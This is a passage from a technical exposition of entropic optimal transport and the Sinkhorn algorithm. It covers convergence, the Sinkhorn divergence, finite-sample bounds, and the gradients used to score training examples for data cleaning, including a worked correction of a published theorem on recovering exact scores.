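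The guarantee is weak because it covers the worst possible cost tables, for which the number of iterations really can grow exponentially in 1/ε. Other analyses give bounds that avoid this exponential growth. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) showed that the algorithm can approximate the exact transport cost in time almost proportional to the size of the cost table. For two sets of n examples and a tolerated error of δ, the number of operations grows at most as n² log n / δ³. Exact solvers need about n³ log n operations, but their running time doesn't depend on δ, while halving δ can make the Sinkhorn algorithm eight times slower.

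Wang (2026), in *Effective dynamics of the Sinkhorn algorithm*, studied Sinkhorn runs with small ε. The potentials move in straight lines, changing in every iteration by almost the same amount, which is proportional to ε, until they reach a corner and change direction. Wang proves that the dual value comes within roughly ε of its maximum after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε, whereas earlier analyses suggested 1/ε².

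The small example shows why. Suppose the algorithm starts from f = (0, 0, 0) with a very small ε. The first update makes the price at validation point 2 higher than the price at validation point 0 by 1, and this gap must shrink to zero. While the gap is positive, the mass at training points 1 and 5 goes to validation point 2. That point therefore receives 2/3 of the mass instead of 1/2, and validation point 0 receives only 1/3. Each later update lowers the price at point 2 by ε log(4/3) and raises the price at point 0 by ε log(3/2), so the gap shrinks by ε log 2. Closing it takes about 144 iterations when ε = 0.01 and about 1,443 when ε = 0.001.

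The constant in Wang's result depends on the masses and costs, so the result doesn't give an iteration count for a new dataset. In practice, people usually stop when the row and column sums are close enough to the required masses. Cuturi recommends a fixed number of iterations, because checking convergence takes time on parallel hardware, and used 20 for the digits.

### The distance from a dataset to itself

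The exact distance from a dataset to itself is zero, since all the mass can stay where it is. The regularised value is not zero, because leaving all the mass in place is the most selective plan and has the largest penalty. For the two validation points at 0 and 2 and ε = 1, the regularised value from the set to itself is 0.566.

Entropic regularisation biases the distance towards training sets that are less varied than the validation set. Suppose the validation points are at 0 and 2, the ground cost is squared distance, and ε = 4. The regularised distance from the validation set to an exact copy of itself is 1.52. If the training set is instead many copies of a single point at 1, every route costs 1, the plan spreads mass evenly over the routes, and the distance is 1. The regularised distance therefore ranks a training set with one repeated point above a perfect copy.

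The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each set's regularised distance to itself:

S(a, b) = OT(a, b) − ½ OT(a, a) − ½ OT(b, b),

where OT is the regularised value. A perfect copy now gets 0, and the repeated point gets 1 − 0 − 0.76 = 0.24. According to Kokot and Luedtke (2025), in *Coreset selection for the Sinkhorn divergence and generic smooth divergences*, the correction gives the regularised distance the properties of a statistical divergence, which it otherwise lacks.

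In the main example with ε = 1, the training set's distance to itself is 0.876, so the divergence is 1.711 − 0.438 − 0.283 = 0.990. The correction also applies to single examples. Subtracting each training example's potential for transporting the training set onto itself changes f from (0.566, 1, 3.566) to (0.175, 0.616, 3.028). This removes most of what the blurring had added to the potential of the training point at 0.

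For very large ε, all three plans are evenly spread, and the divergence is the mean distance between the two sets minus half the mean distance within each set. This equals half the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with the kernel −|x − y|. The Sinkhorn divergence therefore interpolates between a Wasserstein distance at small ε and an MMD at large ε.

The correction isn't free. The training set's cost table against itself has N² entries, which for 50,000 images means 10 gigabytes instead of 2.

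### Sampling error

With a fixed ε, the regularised value converges at the rate n^(−1/2) in any dimension, while the exact distance converges at n^(−1/d). *Low-Budget Active Learning through Entropic Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a similar result for the Sinkhorn divergence, which combines three such values.

But the bound on the error still depends on the dimension through ε. *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport* (González-Sanz, Nutz and Stromme, 2026) splits the error into random variation between samples and a systematic error. For two samples of n examples each, the variance is at most 4c²/n, where c is the largest cost, whatever ε and the dimension are. The bound on the systematic error is proportional to ε^(−α/2) / √n, where α is slightly more than the smaller of the two intrinsic dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving ε multiplies this bound by about 32, and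 making up for that takes about 1,024 times as many examples, just as halving the exact distance does.

Choosing a small reference set carefully is worthwhile with regularisation, unlike with the exact distance. For the Sinkhorn divergence, Kokot and Luedtke prove that a well-chosen weighted subset of slightly more than (log n)^d points can match the accuracy of a random sample of n points in d dimensions. With n = 10,000, that is about 780 points in three dimensions but over four billion in ten, so the result doesn't help in ten dimensions unless n is extremely large.

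Scoring depends more on the potentials than on the total transport cost, and errors in individual potentials are harder to control. González-Sanz and colleagues bound the average squared error of the potentials by a constant times ε^(−(7d+4)) / n. In ten dimensions, halving ε multiplies this bound by 2^74. Their theorem also assumes that each distribution fills a convex region with no gaps, whereas a good embedding leaves gaps between the classes.

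An average can hide a large error on a few examples, and those may be the ones somebody inspects. *Uniform Statistical Convergence of Empirical Sinkhorn Potentials* (Belomestny, August 2026) bounds the largest error in the potential of any example, up to an added constant. The bound shrinks as n^(−1/2), but in general it grows exponentially in 1/ε. With costs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it is of the order of 10^20 / √n, while the potentials of any two examples differ by at most 1.

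Belomestny also finds cases where the error is far smaller. In one, there are finitely many possible points, the routes in the exact plan connect all of them to one another, every unused route has a cost strictly greater than the sum of the potentials at its two ends, and ε is small enough. The error is then proportional to ε / √n. The example with 0, 1 and 5 against 0 and 2 is such a case. Its four routes determine the exact potentials, and slightly changing the proportions of the points would not change the routes or the potentials.

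The cats and dogs from the discussion of exact transport, with a single embedding for each group, are the opposite case. If the two are equally common in reality, the exact plan has no route between the groups, so nothing ties the cats' price to the dogs'. Suppose the distance between the groups is 1 and the training sample happens to be 51% cats, which is a typical deviation for 2,500 photographs, while the validation set is exactly balanced. Every cat's potential should equal every dog's, but it comes out higher:

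| | Exact | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat potential minus dog potential | 1 | 0.61 | 0.011 |

For very small imbalances, the difference is the excess share of cats multiplied by 2ε(cosh(1/ε) − 1), which grows roughly like ε × e^(1/ε) as ε shrinks. The exponential growth in 1/ε therefore does occur for data in separate clusters and is not just a result of loose proofs. Setting ε = 1 almost removes the error, but the plan then sends more than a quarter of the cats' mass to the dogs.

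## The gradient with respect to one data point

A training example affects the transport distance through its mass and its position in the embedding. Deleting a mislabelled photograph changes its mass, while retouching the photograph or retraining the embedding network changes its position. The distance has a gradient with respect to each, but the transport score uses only the mass gradient, which the Sinkhorn algorithm has already computed by the time it finishes.

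### Changing an example's mass

Write a_i for the mass of training example i, which has been 1/N so far but can now vary. By duality, the exact transport cost is

OT(a, b) = the maximum of Σ a_i f_i + Σ b_j g_j, subject to f_i + g_j ≤ C_ij.

The masses appear in the sum but not in the constraints. Suppose each mass changes by a small amount t × δ_i, where the δ_i add up to zero because the total mass has to stay at one. The old potentials still satisfy the constraints, so the new cost is at least the old cost plus t Σ δ_i f_i. The new optimal potentials, f′, also satisfied the constraints before the change, when they could not do better than the old ones. So the new cost is at most the old cost plus t Σ δ_i f′_i. Together,

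Σ δ_i f_i ≤ (new cost − old cost)/t ≤ Σ δ_i f′_i.

If the optimal potentials are unique up to a constant, f′ approaches f as t shrinks to zero, and the rate of change is Σ δ_i f_i. The gradient with respect to the mass of example i is therefore its potential f_i.

This is a case of the envelope theorem. At a maximum, small changes to f and g have no first-order effect on the value, so only the direct effect of changing the masses matters. For the haulage firm, an extra unit of mass at example i earns f_i. Its prices were already optimal, so adjusting them slightly in response earns almost nothing more.

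In the regularised problem, the masses also appear in the penalty. Differentiating the regularised dual with f and g fixed gives

f_i − ε Σ_j b_j exp((f_i + g_j − C_ij)/ε).

Row i of the plan has to add up to a_i, so the sum equals 1 and the slope is f_i − ε. The ε is the same for every example and cancels when the δ_i add up to zero. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues prove this with the same pair of inequalities in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018). They also prove that the regularised potentials are always unique up to a constant, so the regularised value has a gradient for every choice of masses.

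The exact cost does not always have a gradient with respect to the mass on a training point. Suppose the training and validation sets each have one point at 0 and one at 1. The cost is zero, and moving mass t from either training point to the other raises it to t, so the cost has a kink there. The potentials (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1) are all optimal for the training points, and an exact solver may return any of them. The first makes the point at 1 look bad, while the last makes it look good. Regularised potentials are (0, 0) up to a constant, by symmetry.

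Cuturi and Doucet (2013) made early use of the mass gradient in *Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters*. They averaged several distributions by finding the one with the smallest mean transport cost to all of them. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on a fixed set of points. Each iteration averages the potentials from the separate transport problems, multiplies each weight by exp(−step size × mean potential), and rescales the weights to add up to one, so points with high potentials lose weight. Exact potentials would have taken too long to compute, so they used regularised ones. Averaging about 5,000 images of a handwritten digit this way took about two hours on a graphics processor.

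Scoring a training set needs only the first of these steps. Following the gradient all the way to the minimum would be a bad way to clean data, because with a single validation set, the weights at the minimum give each validation example's mass to the training example nearest to it. For example, if the training points are 0, 1 and 5 and the validation points are 0 and 2, the training weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With 50,000 training and 10,000 validation images, at least 40,000 training images would normally end up with no weight, and most of them could be good.

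### Removing the constant

Potentials are determined only up to an additive constant, so the value of a single potential is not meaningful by itself. For the small example, one solver may return (0, 1, 3) and another (−3, −2, 0). The rate Σ δ_i f_i is the same for both because the δ_i add up to zero. To get a value for one data point, we therefore have to specify where its extra mass comes from.

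Just and colleagues take it in equal parts from all the other training examples. Then δ_i = 1 for the example in question and −1/(N − 1) for each of the others, which gives the transport score, or "calibrated gradient":

score_i = f_i − (sum of the other potentials)/(N − 1).

For the three training points, with f = (0, 1, 3):

| Training point | Potential | Mean of the other potentials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
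| 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A positive score means that putting more mass on the example would increase the distance. Just and colleagues define an example's value as minus this score, but their code page calls the score itself "Value". Anyone using the code should check the sign before deleting the lowest-ranked examples, because using the wrong sign would remove the best data.

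The score also equals N/(N − 1) × (f_i − the mean of all the potentials). It therefore ranks the examples in the same order as the raw potentials, and the subtraction affects only the sign and size of the scores. Cuturi and Doucet had already removed the constant by making the potentials sum to zero. *SAVA* (Kessler, Le and Nguyen, 2024) presents the calibrated gradient as the same convention, though the two differ by a factor of N/(N − 1), which is 1.00002 for 50,000 images.

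The score also predicts the effect of removing an example. Removal takes away a mass of 1/N and spreads it equally over the other examples, which is the same change in reverse, so the predicted change in the distance is −score_i/N. For the point at 5, this is −2.5/3 = −5/6, so the distance should fall from 4/3 to 1/2. The actual distance after removal is also 1/2, because the points at 0 and 1 then have a mass of 1/2 each, and the first stays where it is while the second moves 1 unit to reach 2.

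The other two predictions are also exact. Removing the point at 0 raises the distance to 2, and removing the point at 1 raises it to 3/2. The predictions are exact because f = (0, 1, 3) and g = (0, 0) remain optimal whichever point is removed. In larger datasets the potentials often do not remain optimal, and then the true distance after removal is higher than the prediction, since the old potentials give only a lower bound.

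### The potential as a soft distance

The Sinkhorn update for f shows what a potential measures:

f_i = −ε log Σ_j b_j exp((g_j − C_ij)/ε).

This is a soft minimum of C_ij − g_j over the validation examples, and it becomes the ordinary minimum as ε shrinks to zero. In that limit, if every g_j is zero, the potential is the distance to the nearest validation example. In the small example, the points at 0, 1 and 5 are at distances 0, 1 and 3 from the nearest validation point, and these distances are their exact potentials.

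With ε = 1, the point at 5 has costs of 5 and 3 and a potential of 3.566, which is between the minimum of 3 and the mean of 4. The scores change too:

| Training point | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| ε = 1 | −1.72 | −1.07 | 2.78 |
| ε → infinity | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

The point at 5 stands out in every row, but the gap between the other two narrows as ε grows. With a large ε, the score can identify gross outliers but cannot rank the good examples reliably. Just and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and use the regularised scores in place of the exact ones, based on a theorem that Kessler and colleagues later corrected.

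Because of the offsets g_j, the score depends on more than nearest-neighbour distance. Suppose three training points lie at 0 and one lies at 2, while the validation set has one point at each place. Every training point's nearest-neighbour distance to the validation set is zero, but the training set has too much mass at 0, and a quarter of the total has to move to 2. The exact potentials are g = 0 for the validation point at 0 and g = 2 for the one at 2, with f = 0 for each training point at 0 and f = −2 for the one at 2. The scores are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and −2. The offset is large for the validation point at 2 because few training points are close to it, and this lowers the score of the training point at 2.

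This is useful when a dataset contains thousands of near-copies of the same page, because they all get higher scores, but it doesn't help someone find errors when the two sets differ only in their proportions of classes, as with the cat photographs discussed earlier.

The formula also applies to examples outside the training set, and Feydy and colleagues use it to extend the potentials to the whole space. We can assess a new example using only its costs to the validation examples and the potentials g, without running Sinkhorn again. In the small example, a candidate at 3 has an exact potential of min(3, 1) = 1, and the mean of the existing potentials is 4/3. Adding the candidate to the three training points would give it a mass of 1/4, so the distance should change by (1 − 4/3)/4 = −1/12. The distance does fall from 4/3 to 5/4, so adding an example can help even if it matches no validation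 point.

Feydy and colleagues also prove that potentials change no faster between two points than the ground cost does. When the ground cost is a distance, the potentials of two training examples whose embeddings are 0.01 apart differ by at most 0.01. Near-duplicates therefore get nearly the same score, as do a clean example and a poisoned one that an attacker has placed right next to it.

### Subtracting the self-transport potential

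The entropic penalty affects some examples more than others. Suppose the training set is a perfect copy of the validation set, and the data form tight groups that are far apart compared with ε. The optimal potential of an example in a group containing a fraction ρ of the data is then −(ε/2) log ρ, up to a constant shared by all examples. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.12 for a group with 10% of the data and 0.46 for a group with 0.01%. The rare examples get higher scores than the common ones, although nothing is wrong with any of them.

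The Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts ½ OT(a, a) and ½ OT(b, b), corrects this. Let p_i be example i's potential when the training set is transported onto itself, with the constant chosen so that p is the same for rows and columns. The masses a appear twice in OT(a, a), so its gradient is 2p_i, and half of that is p_i. The last term does not involve the training set. The mass gradient of the divergence is therefore

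f_i − p_i.

When the training set is a perfect copy of the validation set, f_i and p_i are equal up to a constant, so every score is zero. Kokot and Luedtke use the general form of this fact, that the first derivative of a divergence is zero where the two distributions agree. The divergence changes only to second order there, so the scores grow only as the training set departs from the validation set.

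In the small example with ε = 1, the scores based on f_i − p_i are −1.65, −0.99 and 2.63. The score of the point at 5 moves closer to its exact value of 2.5, but the scores of the points at 0 and 1 are still closer together than in the exact problem.

Computing p takes less time than computing f and g. At each step, Feydy and colleagues replace p with the average of its old value and its Sinkhorn update, and find that three steps are usually enough. They also sum the entries of the cost tables without storing them. For points in three dimensions, this let them compute the gradients for 100,000 examples per set in seconds.

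### Moving an example

For the location gradient, the masses stay fixed and the costs change. The set of valid plans does not depend on the costs, so the envelope theorem applies again. A small change to the optimal plan has no first-order effect on the regularised value, so if the cost of one route rises slightly, the value rises by that amount times the mass on the route. *Computational Optimal Transport* gives the same result, that the gradient with respect to C_ij is P_ij.

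When training example x_i moves, all the costs in its row change. By the chain rule,

gradient with respect to x_i = Σ_j P_ij × ∇C(x_i, y_j),

where y_j is validation example j and ∇C is the gradient of the ground cost with respect to x_i. Each destination pulls on the example in proportion to the mass it receives from it.

In the small example, all the mass at 5 goes to the left, so moving that point to the right increases the exact distance by 1/3 per unit. Moving it from 5 to 500 adds 495/3 = 165, which is why the distance rose from 1.33 to 166.33 in the earlier comparison. The point at 1 sends half of its mass to the left and half to the right, so its location gradient is zero. The training point at 0 lies exactly on a validation point, where the absolute distance has a kink, so its location gradient does not exist.

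The location gradient is a poor way to find bad examples when the ground cost is a distance, because its length is never more than 1/N. Moving the point from 5 to 500 leaves its gradient unchanged but raises its potential from 3 to 498. The location gradient is useful for repairing an example, since it gives the direction in which to move it.

With squared distance as the ground cost, the gradient is

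(2/N) × (x_i − the average destination of its mass),

so it does grow with distance. Cuturi and Doucet set this gradient to zero by replacing each point with the average of its destinations. Applied to the small example, one such step turns the training points 0, 1 and 5 into 0, 1 and 2. If the example is a photograph, the chain rule can carry the gradient further back through the embedding network to the pixels.

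### When to differentiate through the Sinkhorn algorithm

Both gradients rely on the regularised value being an optimum. Programs often return only the cost of the regularised plan, without the penalty. The plan minimises cost plus penalty, so a small change in the plan can lower the cost alone, and we can no longer treat the plan as fixed when differentiating that cost.

The difference can reverse the sign of the gradient. Put two training points at −½ and ½ and two validation points at −1 and 1, with squared distance as the ground cost and ε = 2. The table shows what happens as both training points move outwards, towards the validation points:

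| Quantity | Value | Change per unit of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cost | 0.25 | −1 |
| Regularised value | 1.01 | +0.08 |
| Cost of the regularised plan | 0.79 | −0.71 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 0.22 | −0.68 |

The fixed-plan formula gives +0.08, which is the correct gradient of the regularised value but not of the plan's transport cost. The regularised value favours training sets that are less spread out than the validation set. The transport cost falls as the points move apart, because the plan becomes more selective.

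Luise, Rudi and colleagues (2018) argue for using the plan's cost in *Differential Properties of Sinkhorn Approximation for Learning with Wasserstein Distance*. Its error relative to the exact cost shrinks exponentially as ε goes to zero, while the error of the regularised value shrinks only in proportion to ε. In the small example with ε = 1, the mass gradient of the plan's cost gives scores of −1.88, −0.74 and 2.62, which are closer to the exact −2, −0.5 and 2.5 than the regularised scores are. But these scores are no longer the potentials, so computing them takes an extra step.

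One option is unrolling, which records every Sinkhorn update and applies the chain rule backwards through them. This works for any quantity calculated from the plan and needs no new mathematics, but the memory grows with the number of iterations. With 50,000 training and 10,000 validation images, storing a 2-gigabyte table for each update would take 400 gigabytes after 100 iterations, since each iteration has two updates. Eisenberger, Toker and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Implicit Sinkhorn Differentiation*, note that this can lead people to run too few iterations, which harms their results.

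Implicit differentiation avoids storing the iterations. At the solution, the plan has the required row and column sums. These N + M equations must still hold after a small change in the masses or costs, which determines how the potentials change. One equation is redundant, so there are N + M − 1 unknowns. Eisenberger and colleagues reduce the backward calculation to one linear system of that size, whose matrix has the masses on the diagonal and the plan in the off-diagonal blocks. For the images above, the system has 59,999 unknowns and the full matrix takes about 14 gigabytes, regardless of the number of iterations.

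These methods are sometimes unnecessary even when they seem to be needed. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to match images with text, and its loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a fixed target plan to the regularised plan. The two plans have the same row and column sums, so the potentials appear in the loss only through their averages. These averages make up the dual value, so the envelope theorem applies. The gradient with respect to the similarity table is the difference between the two plans divided by ε, and computing it was up to 50 times faster than implicit differentiation.

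Computing transport scores requires no differentiation if the potentials have converged. *Approximation and computation of the geodesic Sinkhorn distance* (2026) relies on the same property to avoid a backward pass. Feydy and colleagues found that using it cut the time needed to compute the Sinkhorn divergence and its location gradient by a factor of two to three.

*Computational Optimal Transport* instead recommends unrolling when compute allows only a few iterations, because the potentials and the plan are accurate gradients only at the optimum. Unrolling gives the exact gradient of whatever the program computed, but that may not be close to the gradient at convergence. According to *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026), the error in the derivatives of an iterative algorithm can grow at first, even while the iterates get closer to the solution.

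Stopping the algorithm early affects the scores more than the distance. In the small example with ε = 1, starting from f = (0, 0, 0), one update of g and one of f give a dual value of 1.648, which is within 4% of the final 1.711. The scores are then −1.18, −1.12 and 2.31, instead of −1.72, −1.07 and 2.78. The score of the point at 0 is off by almost a third and nearly equal to that of the point at 1. Small errors in the potentials barely change the dual value because it is flat near its maximum, but they directly change the scores. Anyone ranking examples should therefore check that the potentials have settled, as well as the distance.

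## How well the gradient predicts the effect of removing an example

The transport score measures the effect of moving a tiny amount of mass onto an example. Deleting an example during data cleaning is a much larger change, since it moves the example's whole mass of 1/N onto the others. With training points 0, 1 and 5 and validation points 0 and 2, the prediction −score/N was exact for all three deletions, but adding one more validation point can make it inexact.

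### Several optimal sets of potentials

Put the third validation point at 3, so that every point has a mass of 1/3. The cheapest plan sends 0 to 0, 1 to 2 and 5 to 3, and the distance is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. Here are two sets of potentials that fit this plan:

| f at 0, 1, 5 | g at 0, 2, 3 | Scores of 0, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, −1 | −2, −0.5, 2.5 |
| 0, −1, −1 | 0, 2, 3 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |

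Both sets satisfy f_i + g_j ≤ C_ij for every pair and have a dual value of 1, so an exact solver may return either. With the first set, the point at 5 looks by far the worst, and deleting it should lower the distance by 5/6. With the second set, deleting that point should raise the distance by 1/6.

The distance actually rises, from 1 to 7/6, because the points at 0 and 1 match the validation points at 2 and 3 poorly. Deleting the point at 0 raises it to 5/3, and deleting the point at 1 raises it to 3/2. No set of potentials can predict that every deletion raises the distance, because transport scores, and therefore the predicted changes, always sum to zero.

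Just and colleagues say the potentials are not unique because one constraint is redundant (the two sets have the same total mass), and they remove that constraint by setting one potential to zero. Kessler and colleagues also describe the potentials as unique up to a constant, but this isn't always true. In the example, setting f = 0 at the training point 0 fixes the constant, but f at 1 can still be anything from −1 to 1, and f at 5 can exceed f at 1 by anything from 0 to 2.

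A correct rule for the rate of change has to take all of these potentials into account. When the masses change by t × δ_i, the inequality from the derivation of the gradient holds for every optimal f, so the distance changes at a rate of at least Σ δ_i f_i for each of them. The rate is also no higher than the largest of these sums. A linear programme has finitely many corner solutions, and a corner that was not optimal before the change was worse by some fixed amount, which a small enough t cannot make up. Therefore

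rate of change = the maximum, over all optimal f, of Σ δ_i f_i.

Adding mass to an example changes the distance at a rate equal to its largest possible score. Taking mass away changes it at a rate equal to minus its smallest possible score. For the three training points:

| Training point | Smallest score | Largest score | Distance after deletion, from the smallest score | Actual distance after deletion |
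|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 | 5/3 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 1.5/3 = 3/2 | 3/2 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 + 0.5/3 = 7/6 | 7/6 |

All three predictions are now exact, but each of the three smallest scores comes from a different set of potentials. Finding them generally requires solving a separate linear programme for each training example, so the method loses its main attraction, which is that a single solution provides all the scores.

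The Sinkhorn algorithm removes the ambiguity, since regularised potentials are unique, but the error remains. As ε shrinks, the regularised f approaches (0, 0, 1), the centre of the set of optimal potentials. The point at 5 then has a score of 1, so the predicted drop in distance from deleting it is 1/3.

Potentials are unique when the routes in the optimal plan connect all the examples to one another, as they did with validation points 0 and 2. In the new example the plan has three separate routes, and the potentials on one route can shift relative to those on another. This can also happen at the sizes used in most of Just and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which have 50,000 training and 10,000 validation images. Each validation image has five times the mass of a training image, so there is an optimal plan that sends every training image whole to a single validation image. That plan has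 50,000 routes, but connecting 60,000 images takes at least 59,999. If no other plan is optimal, the images fall into 10,000 separate groups, each with one validation image and five training images, and the potentials are not unique.

How much this matters depends on how far the groups' prices can move before they exceed the cost of some unused route. The differences in potential within a group are fixed, so a badly corrupted image that shares a validation image with four ordinary ones will always have a higher potential than those four. The order of ordinary images in different groups is much less certain.

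### The size of the step

Unique potentials can also give a wrong prediction, because they remain optimal only for a limited range of masses. In the example with validation points 0 and 2, write a_0 and a_5 for the masses at training points 0 and 5. The plan sends a_0 from 0 to 0, 1/2 − a_0 from 1 to 0, 1/2 − a_5 from 1 to 2, and a_5 from 5 to 2. The potentials (0, 1, 3) are optimal as long as none of these amounts is negative, so neither a_0 nor a_5 can exceed 1/2. Deleting any one of the three points raises a_0, a_5 or both to exactly 1/2, so all three predictions were exact. Adding two more copies of the point at 5 changes the masses to 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so a_5 exceeds 1/2. The old potentials then predict a distance of 2, but the actual distance is 2.2.

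Just and colleagues measured this range in their experiments. The potentials stayed optimal for changes of about 5% to 25% of one example's mass, in either direction, and the size of the dataset did not seem to matter. Removing an example changes its mass by 100%, which is well outside the range.

To test larger changes, they computed the distance between two subsets of CIFAR-10, chose two images, and varied the mass of each from zero (deletion) to double (duplication). The predicted change in the distance stayed close to the actual change throughout, with small deviations for the largest steps. This is encouraging, but a test on two images cannot establish whether the ranking of thousands is right. Many good images have similar scores, so an error barely visible on a plot of one image can still move it past hundreds of others.

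The direction of the error is known, at least. Since the old potentials give a lower bound on the new distance, every example i satisfies

distance after deletion − distance before ≥ −score_i/N.

If an example's score is zero or negative, deleting it cannot lower the exact distance, whichever optimal potentials the solver returned. A positive score limits how much deleting the example can lower the distance, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In the example with validation points 0, 2 and 3, the point at 5 had a score of 2.5, so deleting it could have lowered the distance by at most 5/6. Deleting it actually increased the distance slightly.

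With unique exact potentials, the score is exactly right for small changes and then suddenly wrong. The regularised value has no kinks, so its error grows gradually from the start. With ε = 1 and validation points 0 and 2 again, deleting each training point has these effects:

| Deleted point | Change predicted by regularised score | Actual change in regularised value | Actual change in exact distance |
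|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.572 | +0.669 | +0.667 |
| 1 | +0.355 | +0.355 | +0.167 |
| 5 | −0.928 | −0.831 | −0.833 |

The prediction for the point at 5 overstates the benefit by about 12%. The order of the three points is correct.

The problem can be much worse when many examples are deleted at once, as they usually are when people clean datasets. In the cats and dogs example, each group has one embedding and the groups are a distance of 1 apart. The training set has 60 cats and 40 dogs, all of them good photographs, and the validation set is half and half, so the distance between them is 0.1. Every cat has a score of about 0.4, which correctly predicts the effect of deleting one cat. Deleting 20 cats brings the distance to zero. But all 60 cats share the same score, so deleting the worst-ranked 40% of the data removes 40 of them. The remaining 20 cats and 40 dogs are at a distance of 0.167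 from the validation set, further away than at the start. Deleting in small batches and recomputing the scores after each one would prevent this, because the cats' scores would fall below the dogs' as soon as cats became the minority.

### The theorem on recovering exact scores

According to the theorem with which Just and colleagues justify using regularised scores, the exact difference between two examples' scores can be calculated from the regularised solution alone. For training examples i and k and any validation example j, with P as the regularised plan, the formula is

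score_i − score_k = (regularised score_i − regularised score_k) − ε × N/(N − 1) × (1/P_kj − 1/P_ij).

This is the version in their appendix. In the main text both fractions have the same indices and would cancel.

The small example is enough to test it. For the training points 0 and 1 against validation points 0 and 2, the exact scores are −2 and −0.5, so the true difference is −1.5. With ε = 1 the regularised scores differ by −0.65. Taking validation point 0 as j, the plan has P_ij = 0.294 and P_kj = 0.167, and the formula gives

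−0.65 − 1.5 × (6 − 3.41) ≈ −4.5.

Taking validation point 2 instead, it gives about +28. Since the theorem allows any j, these two answers ought to be equal.

Kessler and colleagues found two errors in the proof, both in the step that sets the slope of the total cost with respect to P_ij to zero.

The proof's first error concerns the exact problem, where it includes Lagrange multipliers for the row and column constraints but ignores the constraint that no entry of the plan can be negative. Setting the derivative to zero then requires f_i + g_j = C_ij for every pair of examples (up to sign convention), as if the optimal plan moved mass between every pair. Usually no f and g satisfy all these equations. For example, the costs from training points 0, 1 and 5 to validation point 0 are 2 less than, equal to, and 2 more than their costs to validation point 2, so the difference between the two g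 values would have to equal −2, 0 and 2 at the same time.

The second error is in the entropic penalty, which appears in the proof as ε Σ log(P_ij / (a_i b_j)), without the factor P_ij in front of the logarithm. Kessler and colleagues suggest that this may have been a typo, but the error carries into the derivative, which is given as ε/P_ij when it should be ε log(P_ij / (a_i b_j)) + ε. The reciprocals in the theorem come from this incorrect derivative.

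The correct relation takes only a few lines to derive. Let h_ij = C_ij − f_i − g_j be the slack of a route, the amount by which the exact prices fall short of its cost. It is zero on every route that the exact plan uses and never negative. Then

C_ij = f_i + g_j + h_ij.

The formula for the regularised plan, solved for the cost, gives

C_ij = f^ε_i + g^ε_j − ε log(P_ij / (a_i b_j)),

where f^ε and g^ε are the regularised potentials. Set the two right-hand sides equal, write the same equation for example k, and subtract. The terms that depend only on j cancel, which leaves

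f_i − f_k = (f^ε_i − f^ε_k) − ε log[(P_ij/a_i) / (P_kj/a_k)] + h_kj − h_ij.

Multiplying by N/(N − 1) turns differences in potentials into differences in scores. For the points 0 and 1, when j is validation point 0, the exact plan uses both routes, so both slacks are zero. The right-hand side is −0.434 − 0.566 = −1, and multiplying by N/(N − 1) = 1.5 gives the true score difference, −1.5. When j is validation point 2, the route from point 0 has a slack of 2, and the right-hand side is −0.434 + 1.434 − 2 = −1 again.

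Kessler and colleagues' paper gives the correction term a plus sign in the main text and a minus sign in the last line of the proof. Their f is minus the usual potential and their h is minus the slack. The plus sign is consistent with their f, but f is then minus the rate at which the distance changes, so the minus sign is correct for true rates. Using the plus sign with true rates would give a difference of +0.2 between the points 0 and 1, making the point that coincides with a validation point look worse than the one that doesn't.

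The corrected formula is true but does not help to recover exact scores. The slack h_ij depends on the exact potentials, which are what we wanted to find. In fact, the regularised terms cancel completely. By the formula for the regularised plan,

(f^ε_i − f^ε_k) − ε log[(P_ij/a_i) / (P_kj/a_k)] = C_ij − C_kj,

so the corrected theorem reduces to f_i − f_k = C_ij − C_kj + h_kj − h_ij. This is just the definition of slack written twice and subtracted, and nothing from the Sinkhorn algorithm remains in it.

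If the exact plan sends mass from both i and k to the same validation example, both slacks are zero and the difference in potentials equals the difference in costs. The regularised plan often suggests which routes the exact plan uses. With ε = 1, it puts masses of 0.294, 0.167, 0.167 and 0.294 on the four routes in the exact plan, and 0.040 on each of the two unused routes. One can guess the routes, compute the potentials from them, and check that f_i + g_j ≤ C_ij for every pair. If this holds and the routes can carry the required masses, the potentials are exact. For 50,000 images, this amounts to solving the exact problem from a good starting point.

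Just and colleagues' formula doesn't support their conclusion that the correction is negligible with ε = 0.1 and that the regularised scores can therefore be used directly for ranking. With 50,000 training images, no entry of the plan can exceed 1/50,000, so each reciprocal is at least 50,000. Two such reciprocals would have to be almost equal for 0.1 times their difference to be small.

The conclusion may still be roughly right for their data, for a different reason. In one of their tests, the distance between two sets of 5,000 examples was 195.64. At ε = 0.1, regularisation can raise that value by at most 0.1 × log 5,000 ≈ 0.85, which is less than half a percent. When ε is this small compared with the costs, the regularised potentials should be close to a set of exact ones if the Sinkhorn algorithm has converged. However, they may still rank the examples differently, and the exact potentials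 may not be unique.

### An objection from leave-one-out rankings

Zhu and colleagues argue that potentials are the wrong thing to use as scores in the first place. Their argument starts from the description of the Wasserstein distance as the largest gap between a function's averages over the two sets, and they call the function with the largest gap the critic. At a training example, it equals minus the potential, up to a constant. Now add a little weight t to training example x. They split the effect on the distance into two terms:

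- the point gap, which is the critic's value at x minus its average over the training set
- the critic shift, which arises because the best critic for the new training set may differ from the old one.

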